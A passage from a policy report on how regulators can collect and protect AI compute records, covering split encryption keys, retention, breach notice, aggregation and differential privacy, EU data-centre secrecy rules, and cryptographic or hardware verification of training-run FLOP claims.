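Encryption helps if the key is stored apart from the data. Ordinary disk encryption protects a stolen disk, but not against an intruder who logs in through an account for which the system decrypts files automatically. Dividing the key among several organizations guards against this. In the method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number, and the software picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. The regulator, the operator and an independent custodian each receive one point on the line.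 Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key.

If the operator, the regulator and the custodian each have an independent 5 percent risk a year of losing their point to a thief, the chance that at least two lose theirs in the same year is about 0.7 percent, and the thief would still need the encrypted file. The operator can't block an investigation by refusing to help, because the regulator and the custodian can open the file without it. But this takes them time, and once the file is open, the analyst's screen and working copy are as exposed as any other file. The regulator should open single records for a stated purpose and never decrypt the whole store for convenience.

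Divided keys suit records that the regulator rarely needs, such as the sealed evidence from an inspection. Officials who check chip-hours every week would soon ask for a permanent working copy, which would defeat the purpose of dividing the keys.

### Setting deletion dates

The longer a record is stored, the more likely it is to be stolen. If a store has a 5 percent risk of theft each year, a record kept there for ten years has about a 40 percent chance of being stolen at some point (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The chance is 5 percent for a record kept for one year and about 1.3 percent for one kept for 90 days.

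These figures are for a single record. A regulator that continually receives new reports will always have something to steal, so its own yearly risk of theft stays at 5 percent, but a short retention period leaves less for a thief to find. It is a weak defense against an intruder who stays for months. The hackers were in the OCC's email for about nine months. In that time, they could have copied about a year of records from a store with a 90-day limit, counting the 90 days already there and everything that arrived during the intrusion.

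The regulator could delete the power readings or utilization logs once it had checked them, and keep its conclusion, such as "this run was below 10^26 FLOP", for years. It would then be unable to recheck an old run if it later suspected fraud. The hashes described above would partly solve this problem if the operator still had the logs.

Deletion also takes legal preparation. US agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and they must keep records that someone has already requested under FOIA. A regulator should get its schedule approved before the first reports arrive. The rule creating the program should also specify who deletes the records, and by when, if the program ends.

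### Watching for theft and telling customers

A regulator needs a log of every query for the same reasons that an operator needs access logs, but a log does little good if nobody reacts to it in time. The OCC noticed an administrative account's unusual activity in other people's mailboxes only about nine months after the hackers broke in. Software should therefore stop unusual copying without waiting for a person to review the log.

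If each account could open only 20 records a day, a thief with one stolen account would need about 20 years to copy 150,000 records. With 100 stolen accounts, it would take 75 days, so the system also needs a limit on total daily access. These limits will sometimes hold up an honest analyst during an urgent investigation, so a second official should be able to lift them. The access log also needs protection, because a thief who read it would learn which developers the regulator was investigating.

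A regulator that finds a breach should warn customers at the same time as operators, using the contact addresses it holds for FOIA notices. EU data protection law gives organizations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to a supervisory authority, and a similar limit would be reasonable here.

A notice sent after 72 hours will often be incomplete, and sometimes wrong, as the SEC's first account was. It should say which stores the intruder could have reached and leave the full list for later. Investigators may occasionally want to watch an intruder before revealing that they know about the breach, so the rule could allow a short delay if a senior official gives written reasons.

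The value of a fast warning depends on what leaked. A developer warned that a thief has seen its next chip reservation can change the dates or book with another operator. It can also alert a data supplier whose contract has been exposed. If detailed network logs reveal its batch size to a rival, it can't do much, which is a good reason for the regulator not to hold those logs at all.

### Encrypted records that must stay secret for years

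Encryption protects a record only until someone breaks it. When an operator sends a file to a regulator, a fast cipher encrypts it with a secret key. A slower public-key method, such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, lets the two computers agree on that key over an open network. An attacker who records the exchange today and breaks the public-key method in 2035 may be able to recover the key and read the file. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

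The risk became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and are withholding their methods.

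They did not name the weakened algorithms either. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), written the day before the joint statement, collects outsiders' guesses, several of which point to widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin also infers from the NSA's advice that some elliptic curves are weaker than people had thought, while RSA with long keys is still acceptable (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). This makes it less safe to assume that older public-key methods will protect a record for another ten years, though it doesn't mean that a thief can read encrypted workload records today.

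Bellovin points out that the danger depends on how long a secret has to last. The NSA has secrets that it wants to keep for 75 years, and most people have none. Workload records fall in between. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb makes the comparison simple. There is a problem if

X + Y > Z

where X is how long the record must stay secret, Y is how long the organization will take to switch to safe encryption, and Z is how long it will be before an attacker can break the old kind. Suppose a regulator needs two years to switch. A chip reservation that matters for one more year is safe if the old encryption lasts three years. The name of a data supplier under a ten-year contract is safe only if it lasts twelve. Nobody outside a small group knows enough about the new findings to estimate Z with much confidence.

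NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organizations to move their high-risk systems first. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Soghoian warns that rushed changes can be expensive and knock important systems offline, which is a serious concern for an agency with decades of old equipment. A new reporting program has no old equipment to replace, so it could use the post-quantum standards from its first day.

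If a regulator re-encrypts existing records with a better method, the new encryption protects only the regulator's own copies. A thief who recorded the original transfer still has the version with the old encryption, even if the regulator deletes its copy. If a record such as a list of data suppliers must stay secret for a decade, it is safer for the operator not to send it.

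## Deciding whether totals can replace raw records

A regulator should ask for the least detailed data it needs to do its job, since records are safest when the operator never sends them. Some tasks require only a single national figure, while others require a log of what one customer's chips did on a particular night. The regulator must also decide how much to publish, because a figure that is harmless in a government file may expose a customer once competitors can read it.

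### Matching the data to the task

The purposes that Heim and colleagues list for operators' records range from following national trends to working out who was responsible after an incident.

| Task | Least detailed data that serves it | What can stay with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Following national trends | Totals across customers | Everything about individual customers |
| Enforcing a compute threshold | One total per customer or run | Telemetry, storage logs, network logs |
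| Finding a run split across operators | Customer totals that the regulator can link | Telemetry, storage logs, network logs |
| Investigating an incident | Raw records of the jobs involved | Records of all other jobs |
| Checking that reported totals are true | Raw records behind some of the totals | The remaining raw records |

A government that wants to know whether universities have enough computing, or how much electricity AI uses, can work from totals. Each operator reports its customers' combined use without naming them, and the government adds up these totals. But the government must choose its categories beforehand, because it can't later split a total of chip-hours into training and inference if the operators didn't count them separately.

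To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator can start with each customer's total compute use. If a customer used less than 10^26 FLOP at an operator over 12 months, it can't have completed a run of that size there in that time, and the regulator needs no further records. A customer above the threshold may have trained one large model or fifty small ones, so the regulator would ask for a total for each run. These totals still need protection. In *Argus Leader*, grocers went to court to keep yearly sales totals for individual stores confidential.

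A customer can stay below the threshold at every operator by dividing a project among them. If four operators each supply 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but none of them has anything to report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI chips, notes that billing records cover only each operator's own customers and omit chips on a developer's own premises. The regulator therefore needs operators to report totals well below the threshold. If operators report every customer above 10^25 FLOP, a customer would need at least 11 operators to hide 10^26. Few customers rent enough chips to reach 10^25.

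Operators have to identify customers in the same way for their totals to be linked, for example by the registration number of the ultimate parent company. Otherwise a developer could hide its full usage by renting through several subsidiaries. Egan and Heim thought that operators would need to cooperate to limit evasion, and asked the government for guidance on how antitrust law treats sharing information for this purpose. Sending the totals only to the regulator would be safer, because operators that exchanged customer figures would learn a good deal about each other's business.

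Totals are of little use for investigating an incident. If someone used rented chips to attack a hospital, investigators would need that job's account, access times and network connections, but not the records of other customers in the same building.

Checking the totals also requires some raw records. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. An inspector could compare randomly chosen totals with the logs behind them. If an operator had misstated a tenth of its totals, 22 checks would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²²). Sampling works badly for the largest runs because there are so few. If an operator misstated one run out of 20, five random checks would miss it three times out of four, so the inspector should check all 20. Sampling cannot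 find a run that the operator left off the list, so the inspector also needs outside evidence such as electricity bills.

### Having the operator report only a flag

A regulator may not need the total, because the operator can compute a label, such as "training" or "not training", or a flag, such as "above 10^26 FLOP", and report only that. Egan and Heim proposed that operators report customers that match high-risk profiles set by the government. According to Ansari, they also suggested that operators count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. Neither step requires the operator to look at a customer's code or data.

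Flags can unintentionally reveal how many chips a developer is using. Suppose the operator sends dated flags at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of 10^26 FLOP. The developer with 60,000 H100s would trigger them about 12, 24, 37 and 49 days into its run. Anyone who read the first two could work out that it was using about 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, which at 40 percent utilization means 60,000 H100s. The operator could avoid this by sending one undated flag per quarter, but the regulator would then lose the early warning, which matters only if it would have used those weeks to act.

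Labels are less reliable than counts. Chip-hours come from a meter, while a label such as "training" usually comes from a classifier. The telemetry classifier described earlier mislabeled about 3 percent of non-training work as training. If an operator hosts 1,000 large jobs and 50 are training, a classifier with that error rate would wrongly flag almost 30 of the other 950. Even if it caught nearly all the training jobs, more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when customers spread their training over several operators. An operator should therefore check each flag before sending it, and the customer should be able to contest it.

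An operator that trains its own models would be reporting on itself, so its flags need closer checking than those of a company that only rents out chips.

Flags also can't show which earlier runs exceed a new threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise that figure to 10^26. Legislators might also lower a threshold. A regulator that had stored only flags at 10^26 FLOP couldn't tell which earlier runs had exceeded 10^25. The operator should therefore keep the FLOP count behind each flag, even after it deletes the telemetry.

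### When a total exposes a customer

Statistical agencies have long known that a published total can reveal a company's figure when a few companies dominate an industry. For example, four customers of one data center might use 50, 30, 4 and 2 million chip-hours in a quarter, and the operator might publish the total of 86 million. The second customer can then subtract its own 30 million and learn that the other three used 56 million. If it guesses that the first customer used all of that, its estimate is only 12 percent too high.

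The p-percent rule is designed to catch such cases. Under this rule, a total is unsafe if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. If T is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution and x₂ is the second-largest, the total fails when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Here the left side is 86 − 50 − 30 = 6. With p at 15, the right side is 7.5, so the total fails and the operator shouldn't publish it. With p at 10, the right side is 5 and the total passes. The rule uses the second-largest contributor because that customer can subtract the most from the total. The third customer can subtract only 4 million and would overestimate the first customer's use by 64 percent. A simpler rule requiring at least three contributors would have allowed the total of 86 million.

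The publisher should keep the value of p secret. If the second customer knows that the total passed with p at 10, it can infer that the two smallest customers together used at least a tenth as much as the largest. The largest therefore used at most 56 ÷ 1.1, or about 50.9 million chip-hours, which is within 2 percent of the actual figure.

The publisher must also count related companies as one customer. If the second and third customers have the same parent, they can subtract their combined 34 million from the total and estimate the first customer's figure at 52 million, only 4 percent too high. National totals create a similar problem among operators, since each knows its own customers' figures. If only two operators serve a country, each can subtract its own total from the national total to get the other's, however many customers they have.

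Totals that pass the test can still reveal a customer's usage when a reader compares them. Suppose the operator sets p at 10 and publishes the 86 million. In the next quarter a new customer uses 20 million chip-hours, the other four use the same as before, and the total rises to 106 million. This total passes easily, because the customers below the top two account for 26 million. But anyone who has heard about the new customer can subtract 86 from 106 to get its 20 million, even a journalist who has no usage of their own to subtract.

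In practice the other customers' use would change too, making the estimate less exact. If their use grew by 5 percent, the journalist would guess 24.3 million, about a fifth too high. The operator shouldn't rely on such errors to protect confidentiality. It can apply the test to the change between quarters as well as to each total, or publish only once a year.

When a total fails the test, statisticians often leave it blank, or "suppress" it. One blank is rarely enough. If a table gives 406 million chip-hours for the country, 120 million for the south and 200 million for the west, a reader can work out the missing 86 million for the north. The publisher has to blank the south too, so that the reader learns only that the two regions used 206 million together, and then check whether that combined figure passes the test. Because there are so few large AI customers, the blanks could spread through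 most of a table, and merging regions or quarters would often preserve more information.

### Adding random noise

Differential privacy adds enough random error to a published figure to hide any one customer's contribution. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Including a particular customer in the data can raise or lower the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1.

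A common method is to draw the error from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the most that one customer can change the total, divided by ε. If one customer can change the total by at most 50 million chip-hours and ε is 1, the scale is 50 million chip-hours. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error, is √2 times the scale, or about 71 million chip-hours.

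The resulting error would be larger than a total of 86 million chip-hours about 18 percent of the time, and about 9 percent of the time the operator would have to publish a negative total.

Raising ε to 10 would cut the standard deviation to about 7 million, but a result could then be 22,000 times as likely with the customer as without it, which hardly protects the customer. The operator could instead count at most 5 million chip-hours per customer. This would also cut the standard deviation to about 7 million, but the total before adding noise would be only 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 16 million. The published figure would leave out most of the computing used by the two largest customers, which AI policy is mainly concerned with.

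The same noise would hardly matter in a total of 20 billion chip-hours used by 5,000 customers, because 71 million is about a third of one percent of that. Differential privacy could therefore suit national statistics on ordinary cloud computing. Repeated releases weaken the protection even there, since four quarterly totals, each with an ε of 1, guarantee only an ε of 4 for the year.

### What hedge funds report

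US financial regulators already collect detailed figures from private funds and publish totals. Congress required this after the 2008 financial crisis so that regulators could see risks building up across many funds. The SEC adopted the reporting form, Form PF, in 2011. Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds use it to report details such as each fund's size, borrowing and types of investment. The largest hedge fund advisers report in more detail, including on their funds' main lenders.

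The form doesn't require a list of every trade. It collects totals such as a fund's borrowing, which is more like a customer's total chip-hours than a switch log. So even a regulator created to look for hidden risks chose to work mostly from summaries.

The law exempts the filings from FOIA and requires other agencies that receive them to keep them equally confidential. Congress can obtain them under a confidentiality agreement. The SEC publishes regular statistics on the whole industry, and it combines, rounds or masks figures that could reveal an adviser's proprietary information.

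Researchers with access to the filings have learned things they could not have learned from the published totals. Mathias Kruttli and three co-authors studied the March 2020 turmoil in the US government bond market, when the average hedge fund trading these bonds cut its exposure by close to 20 percent. By linking funds to their lenders, they found that large, more heavily regulated dealers provided disproportionately more funding during the crisis than other lenders. An industry total would have shown the fall in exposure but not which lenders had kept lending.

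In 2023 the SEC added a requirement that large hedge fund advisers report within 72 hours if a fund has an extreme loss or certain other serious events occur. This is close to an operator-computed flag, because the adviser works out whether such an event has occurred and reports only if it has.

A compute regulator could copy the secrecy provisions and the 72-hour reports more easily than the statistics. Thousands of hedge funds contribute to the SEC's totals, so most of them are hard to identify. Very few developers train the largest models, so a compute regulator would have to publish totals less often or in much broader categories.

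### What European data centers report

The EU collects figures on data centers rather than on their customers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of sites of 500 kilowatts or more to report to a European database every year. They must report each site's name, owner and location, its energy and water use, its server and storage capacity, and how much data flows in and out.

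The Commission can see every report, and each national government can see the reports from its own territory. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. The totals cover installed power, energy and water. The averages include power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means cooling and other overheads use half as much energy as the computing equipment.

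The Commission's disclosure controls are weak by the standards of the p-percent rule. It publishes a country's average for a type or size of data center only if the category has data from at least three sites, but one company could own all three, and there is no test for dominance. Because the Commission weights the averages by energy use, the site that uses the most energy counts most. If three sites use 90, 6 and 4 units of energy and have PUEs of 1.10, 1.50 and 1.60, their weighted average is 1.14, close to the largest site's 1.10.

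The three-site minimum doesn't apply to the national totals for energy and water. If only one site in a small country reported, the national total would reveal that site's figure, unless officials withheld the total on other grounds.

The totals are also incomplete. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, reported that only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770 sites, had filed reports. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the data accurate and reliable. A national total doesn't show which sites are missing or how large they are.

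### The dispute over individual sites

Article 5(5) of the regulation requires officials to keep all reported figures for individual data centers confidential. It classifies these figures in advance as commercially sensitive under the EU's laws on public access to documents and to environmental information. It doesn't stop operators from publishing their own figures, and the directive behind the regulation requires them to publish information about their own sites, except for anything the law protects as a business secret.

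Schmidt and Joyner traced the clause to industry lobbying. A December 2023 draft provided for publication in aggregated form. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed identical articles that would also block freedom-of-information requests. The final March 2024 text included their proposal almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* calls the clause and a related passage in the preamble essentially plagiarized.

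The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a commentary by London barristers, also notes that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and rejected other changes that Microsoft and DigitalEurope wanted. But the barristers found no detailed official explanation for Article 5(5).

In a submission quoted by Landmark Chambers, Microsoft said that competitors would learn from energy and traffic figures which markets were growing, and that attackers would learn from bandwidth figures how much traffic they needed to overwhelm a site. The risk of attack is a good reason to withhold bandwidth figures, but not water use figures.

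The clause protects energy figures equally whether a data center has one large AI customer or hundreds of customers, but secrecy is easiest to defend in the first case. The chips in the 60,000-chip run would use about 121 million kilowatt-hours. A rival that knew the site had done nothing else that year could use this figure to estimate the run's total FLOP. At a site with hundreds of customers, a rival could learn almost nothing about any one of them from the same figure.

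Legal critics object to this lack of distinction. Ten scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules and, in particular, the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. The convention lets governments protect commercial secrets but requires them to interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Landmark Chambers cites a ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that officials must weigh the interests in each case. The committee that oversees the convention also found that Slovakia had violated it by declaring whole categories of nuclear information confidential.

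According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission worries that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. The worry has some basis. *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, from the law firm DLA Piper, describes confidentiality as the most notable difficulty with the reporting rules. But most operators have failed to report even with the secrecy clause in place. Because reporting is a legal duty, penalties would be a more direct remedy than secrecy.

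In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause. Joyner and Schmidt reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026) that the Commission intended to keep the clause largely intact in a planned revision. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft of that revision, which adds a public label for each site. The database would grade PUE and water efficiency from A to G, and the first labels would be due by August 15, 2027.

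The new regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), appeared on September 21. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). WeMove Europe's campaign page *Write to MEPs* (2026) gave November 9 as the deadline for members of Parliament to object, and urged them to do so because Article 5(5) still keeps site data confidential. Anyone relying on the regulation should check whether either body objected.

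The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports complains in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that the labels show efficiency ratios and hide the amounts of water and energy that each site uses. For example, a data center whose computing equipment draws 100 megawatts all year would get an A for water if it used 0.1 liters per kilowatt-hour, but it would use about 88 million liters. One whose equipment draws 1 megawatt would get a G if it used 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour, but it would use less than 10 million. The label would help a customer choose an efficient operator, but a town worried about its water supply needs the site's total.

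### Choosing how much to collect

The best argument for collecting raw records is that regulators don't know in advance what they will need to ask. If a new training method makes total FLOP a poor measure of what a model can do, a regulator with detailed logs could measure old runs differently. It could also compare operators, and might notice that one reports suspiciously low utilization for the same chips and similar jobs. And it could start an investigation without asking the operator for anything, which matters if the operator is the suspect or might warn the customer.

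However, only a thief would use most of the detail in the raw records. Recording nine quantities once per second on each of 60,000 chips produces about 5.6 trillion readings over 120 days. A regulator that wants to know whether the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP needs only one number, the total. If the operator keeps the raw records, a regulator that collects only totals can still investigate, but less quickly and conveniently.

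The argument for totals is better for enforcing a threshold, as long as the operator still has the logs when an inspector asks for them. Keeping those logs conflicts with the advice to delete telemetry quickly. An operator that erases second-by-second readings 30 days after a run may have nothing left to show an inspector who reads its quarterly report two months later.

A rule could require the operator to keep the logs behind each total for 60 days after filing it. The regulator would have to request the logs within that time or accept the total. If there were signs of a serious incident, the regulator could order the operator to keep particular logs for longer. Cryptographic checks on totals might eventually allow earlier deletion, but until they work at this scale, the operator would have to keep some sensitive telemetry for longer than it needs for maintenance.

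## Proving a fact about a training run without handing over the record

An operator may be able to satisfy a regulator without sending it the record. For example, the operator of the earlier run, which used about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100 chips over 90 days, might want to support the claim that the run used less than 10^26 FLOP. It could file a fingerprint of its log, which is the only one of four methods ready for routine use. It could also have the chips sign a statement, prove the training mathematically, or account for everything the data center did.

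### Filing a fingerprint of the log

The operator sends the regulator the claim and a hash of its log. Cryptographers call the hash, a short code for detecting changes to a file, a commitment because the operator can no longer swap the log for another without detection. If the regulator doubts the claim, it asks the operator to show it the log and checks that the log matches the hash.

The operator can reveal individual entries without opening the whole log if it builds a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry separately, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. With one entry per chip per hour, the log of the 90-day run has 43.2 million entries and the tree has 26 levels. To open one entry, the operator shows it along with 26 hashes, less than a kilobyte in all, and the regulator recalculates the path up to the final hash, which it already holds. An inspector could check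 200 randomly chosen chip-hours this way without seeing any other entries. Each entry should include a long random number, because otherwise someone could recover a short entry, such as a utilization figure, by hashing every possible value.

An ordinary computer can hash the log within minutes. Until the regulator challenges the claim, it sees only the claim and the hash, a meaningless string of characters. But the regulator has to trust whoever wrote the log. If the operator's software recorded 10,000 chips when the run used 20,000, the false log would still match its own hash. If the operator files a hash every day, before it knows whether anyone will investigate, it has less time to alter the log before hashing it.

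Checking that the log was accurate when written requires other evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that operators add up the chip-hours of each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours billed. This is a useful check on a rented run because a customer would probably complain about a bill for chips it never used. It is much less useful when the operator trains its own model.

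A regulator could test the record more directly if the developer also committed to the model. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which firmware on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and sends a hash of it to a server that the regulator trusts. Inspectors could later rerun the training between two snapshots and check whether the result is nearly the same. Rerunning 1 percent of the example run would take 432,000 chip-hours, or about $860,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

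For this, the inspectors would need the weights, code and data, which are far more sensitive than the log. Shavit therefore suggested using a separate cluster that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how that could work. The regulator would supply and operate the machines, while the developer would supervise their use and limit how much information leaves the room.

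### Having the chips sign a statement

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides the code and data inside it from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia's H100 uses one for confidential computing. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory, and the chip checks at startup that its firmware is validly signed. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running, which a regulator can verify without access to the chip.

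To support the FLOP claim, the operator and the regulator would agree on a small program that counts operations. It would run alongside the training job and report only whether the total stayed below 10^26, with a signature and a hash identifying the program. The regulator wouldn't learn the number of chips, the dates or the utilization. It would have to trust Nvidia, the firmware and the counting program, and believe that nobody had tampered with the chips. The computing overhead should be modest, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes trusted hardware as fast compared with cryptographic proofs.

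H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of three possible designs for metering an operator that might be dishonest.

The other gap concerns jobs spread over several chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover such jobs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari repeated this limitation a year later but cited the same report, so a rule-maker should ask Nvidia what its current chips support. If each chip could attest only to its own work, the example run would produce 20,000 separate statements, and someone would still have to show that they belonged to one run.

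According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests confidentially. The pilot shows that two parties can test a model without exposing their secrets to each other, but measuring months of training is a much larger task.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The regulator would have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the chip maker.

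The operator, or the developer who owns the run, writes the computation as a very large set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The regulator's software then issues random challenges, which the operator or developer can answer consistently only if the equations hold. Much of training is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

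In each round, the prover sends a simple polynomial and the regulator's software tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. In many of these systems, the software chooses the point from more than 10^76 numbers, so a false polynomial has practically no chance of passing.

A proof of training repeats this for every step, covering the model's predictions, the backward calculation and the update to the weights. The regulator can then work out the FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of data in each step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme that keeps the private dataset hidden, but its public inputs include the learning-rate schedule, the number format and the limits on batches. The earlier table gave hyperparameters like these a high grade. A regulator could learn more about the developer's methods from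 such a proof than from the bill.

Proving training steps takes too much computation to be practical for now. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps of low-rank adaptation, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. According to a November 2026 survey by Xia and colleagues, this system handles models of 3 to 13 billion parameters and takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on a single Nvidia A100. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. In their own tests, a step of the 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of input took 327 seconds to prove. Checking a proof from this system took 14 to 31 percent as long as producing it, so the regulator would need considerable computing power too.

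Proofs of ordinary training, in which all the weights can change, have covered only much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares such proofs, and the largest model it lists had 10.1 million parameters and took 882 seconds per step to prove. If the thousandfold overhead applied to the 90-day run, proving it on the same 20,000 chips would take about 246 years and cost roughly $86 billion. These figures are crudely extrapolated from fine-tuning on one chip, but the true time and cost would have to be thousands of times lower before a regulator could routinely demand such proofs.

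Liang and colleagues greatly reduced their system's proving time by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The researchers added up measurements of the main operations to estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Because the proof doesn't cover training, the proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but the proof also can't show whether the developer used 10^25 FLOP or 10^27. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture.

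For the FLOP claim, an operator could attempt a much smaller proof, showing only that the 43.2 million entries behind its filed hash add up to less than 10^26. Xia and colleagues cite a system that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to a list of about 268 million numbers and prove a statement about it, so a proof about the log might take minutes. The regulator would learn only that the logged total was below the threshold, and would still have to find out whether the log was accurate.

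### Accounting for the rest of the data center

The operator's proof that the 20,000-chip run stayed below 10^26 FLOP covers only that run. The developer could have trained a larger model on other chips in the same building, and the proof would still be valid. To rule that out, the regulator needs to know what all the chips were doing.

Compute accounting compares the work an operator has declared with the work its chips could have done. A data center with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days. The example run used 43.2 million of them. If the operator has signed receipts for other jobs that used 60 million, 4.8 million remain unexplained. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, those hours could supply only 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for another run above 10^26. But the 60 million chip-hours would be enough for such a run at 50 percent utilization, so the receipts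 must show what the jobs were. Other customers therefore have to disclose something to settle a question about this developer.

Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware, called flexHEG, to limit that disclosure. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that has access to all data entering and leaving the chip. For each intermediate result, this processor would sign a receipt recording how many operations went into it, and send the receipt along with the result. Other processors would add up the receipts and produce a statement such as "less than 10^26 FLOP", which is all the regulator would receive. The designers still have to ensure that the receipts don't count the same work twice or omit computing that went into the inputs, but they think these problems are probably solvable.

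An operator without such hardware can estimate the figures, with less certainty. Baker and colleagues describe one method, which divides the declared operations by the chip's peak speed and the highest utilization the job could plausibly have reached. At 40 percent utilization, the 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the example account for all 43.2 million chip-hours. If the regulator thinks a well-run job could have reached 50 percent, the same FLOP account for only 34.6 million, and an honest operator appears to have left 8.6 million unexplained. Power readings could help explain the difference, but using them means collecting more of the telemetry the operator wanted to keep private. Baker and colleagues suggest analyzing such readings on secured chips and releasing only the result.

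The rule also has to define what counts as an operation, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At the same ratio, the 90-day run would come to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold.

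Even a complete record of the computing done at one site doesn't show what a developer ran elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with inspection powers could locate more of the chips. Until it does, it should accept a claim such as "no other run above 10^26 FLOP took place at this site between these dates", but not "this developer trained nothing else".

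### Whether to trust the hardware

Signed statements and receipts prove little if the operator can interfere with the hardware that produces them. Baker and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the hardware can resist interference. Researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features more than once. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related features, across its own products and AMD's. Chip makers also have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security, and the company under scrutiny has the chips in its own building.

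Some chip flaws cannot be fixed after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so a regulator that relied on a faulty feature could be stuck with it for years.

One reply is to put the checking equipment outside the AI chip. Both sides could inspect a power sensor or a network tap (a device that reads traffic between machines), and either would be much cheaper to replace than the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks without requiring a processor that both sides trust. This answers part of the objection but adds a confidentiality risk, because a tap may read the contents of the traffic, while the switch logs discussed earlier record only its timing and volume. Baker and colleagues propose that taps record only a random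 sample, and that the operator be allowed to inspect the taps and limit what they can transmit.

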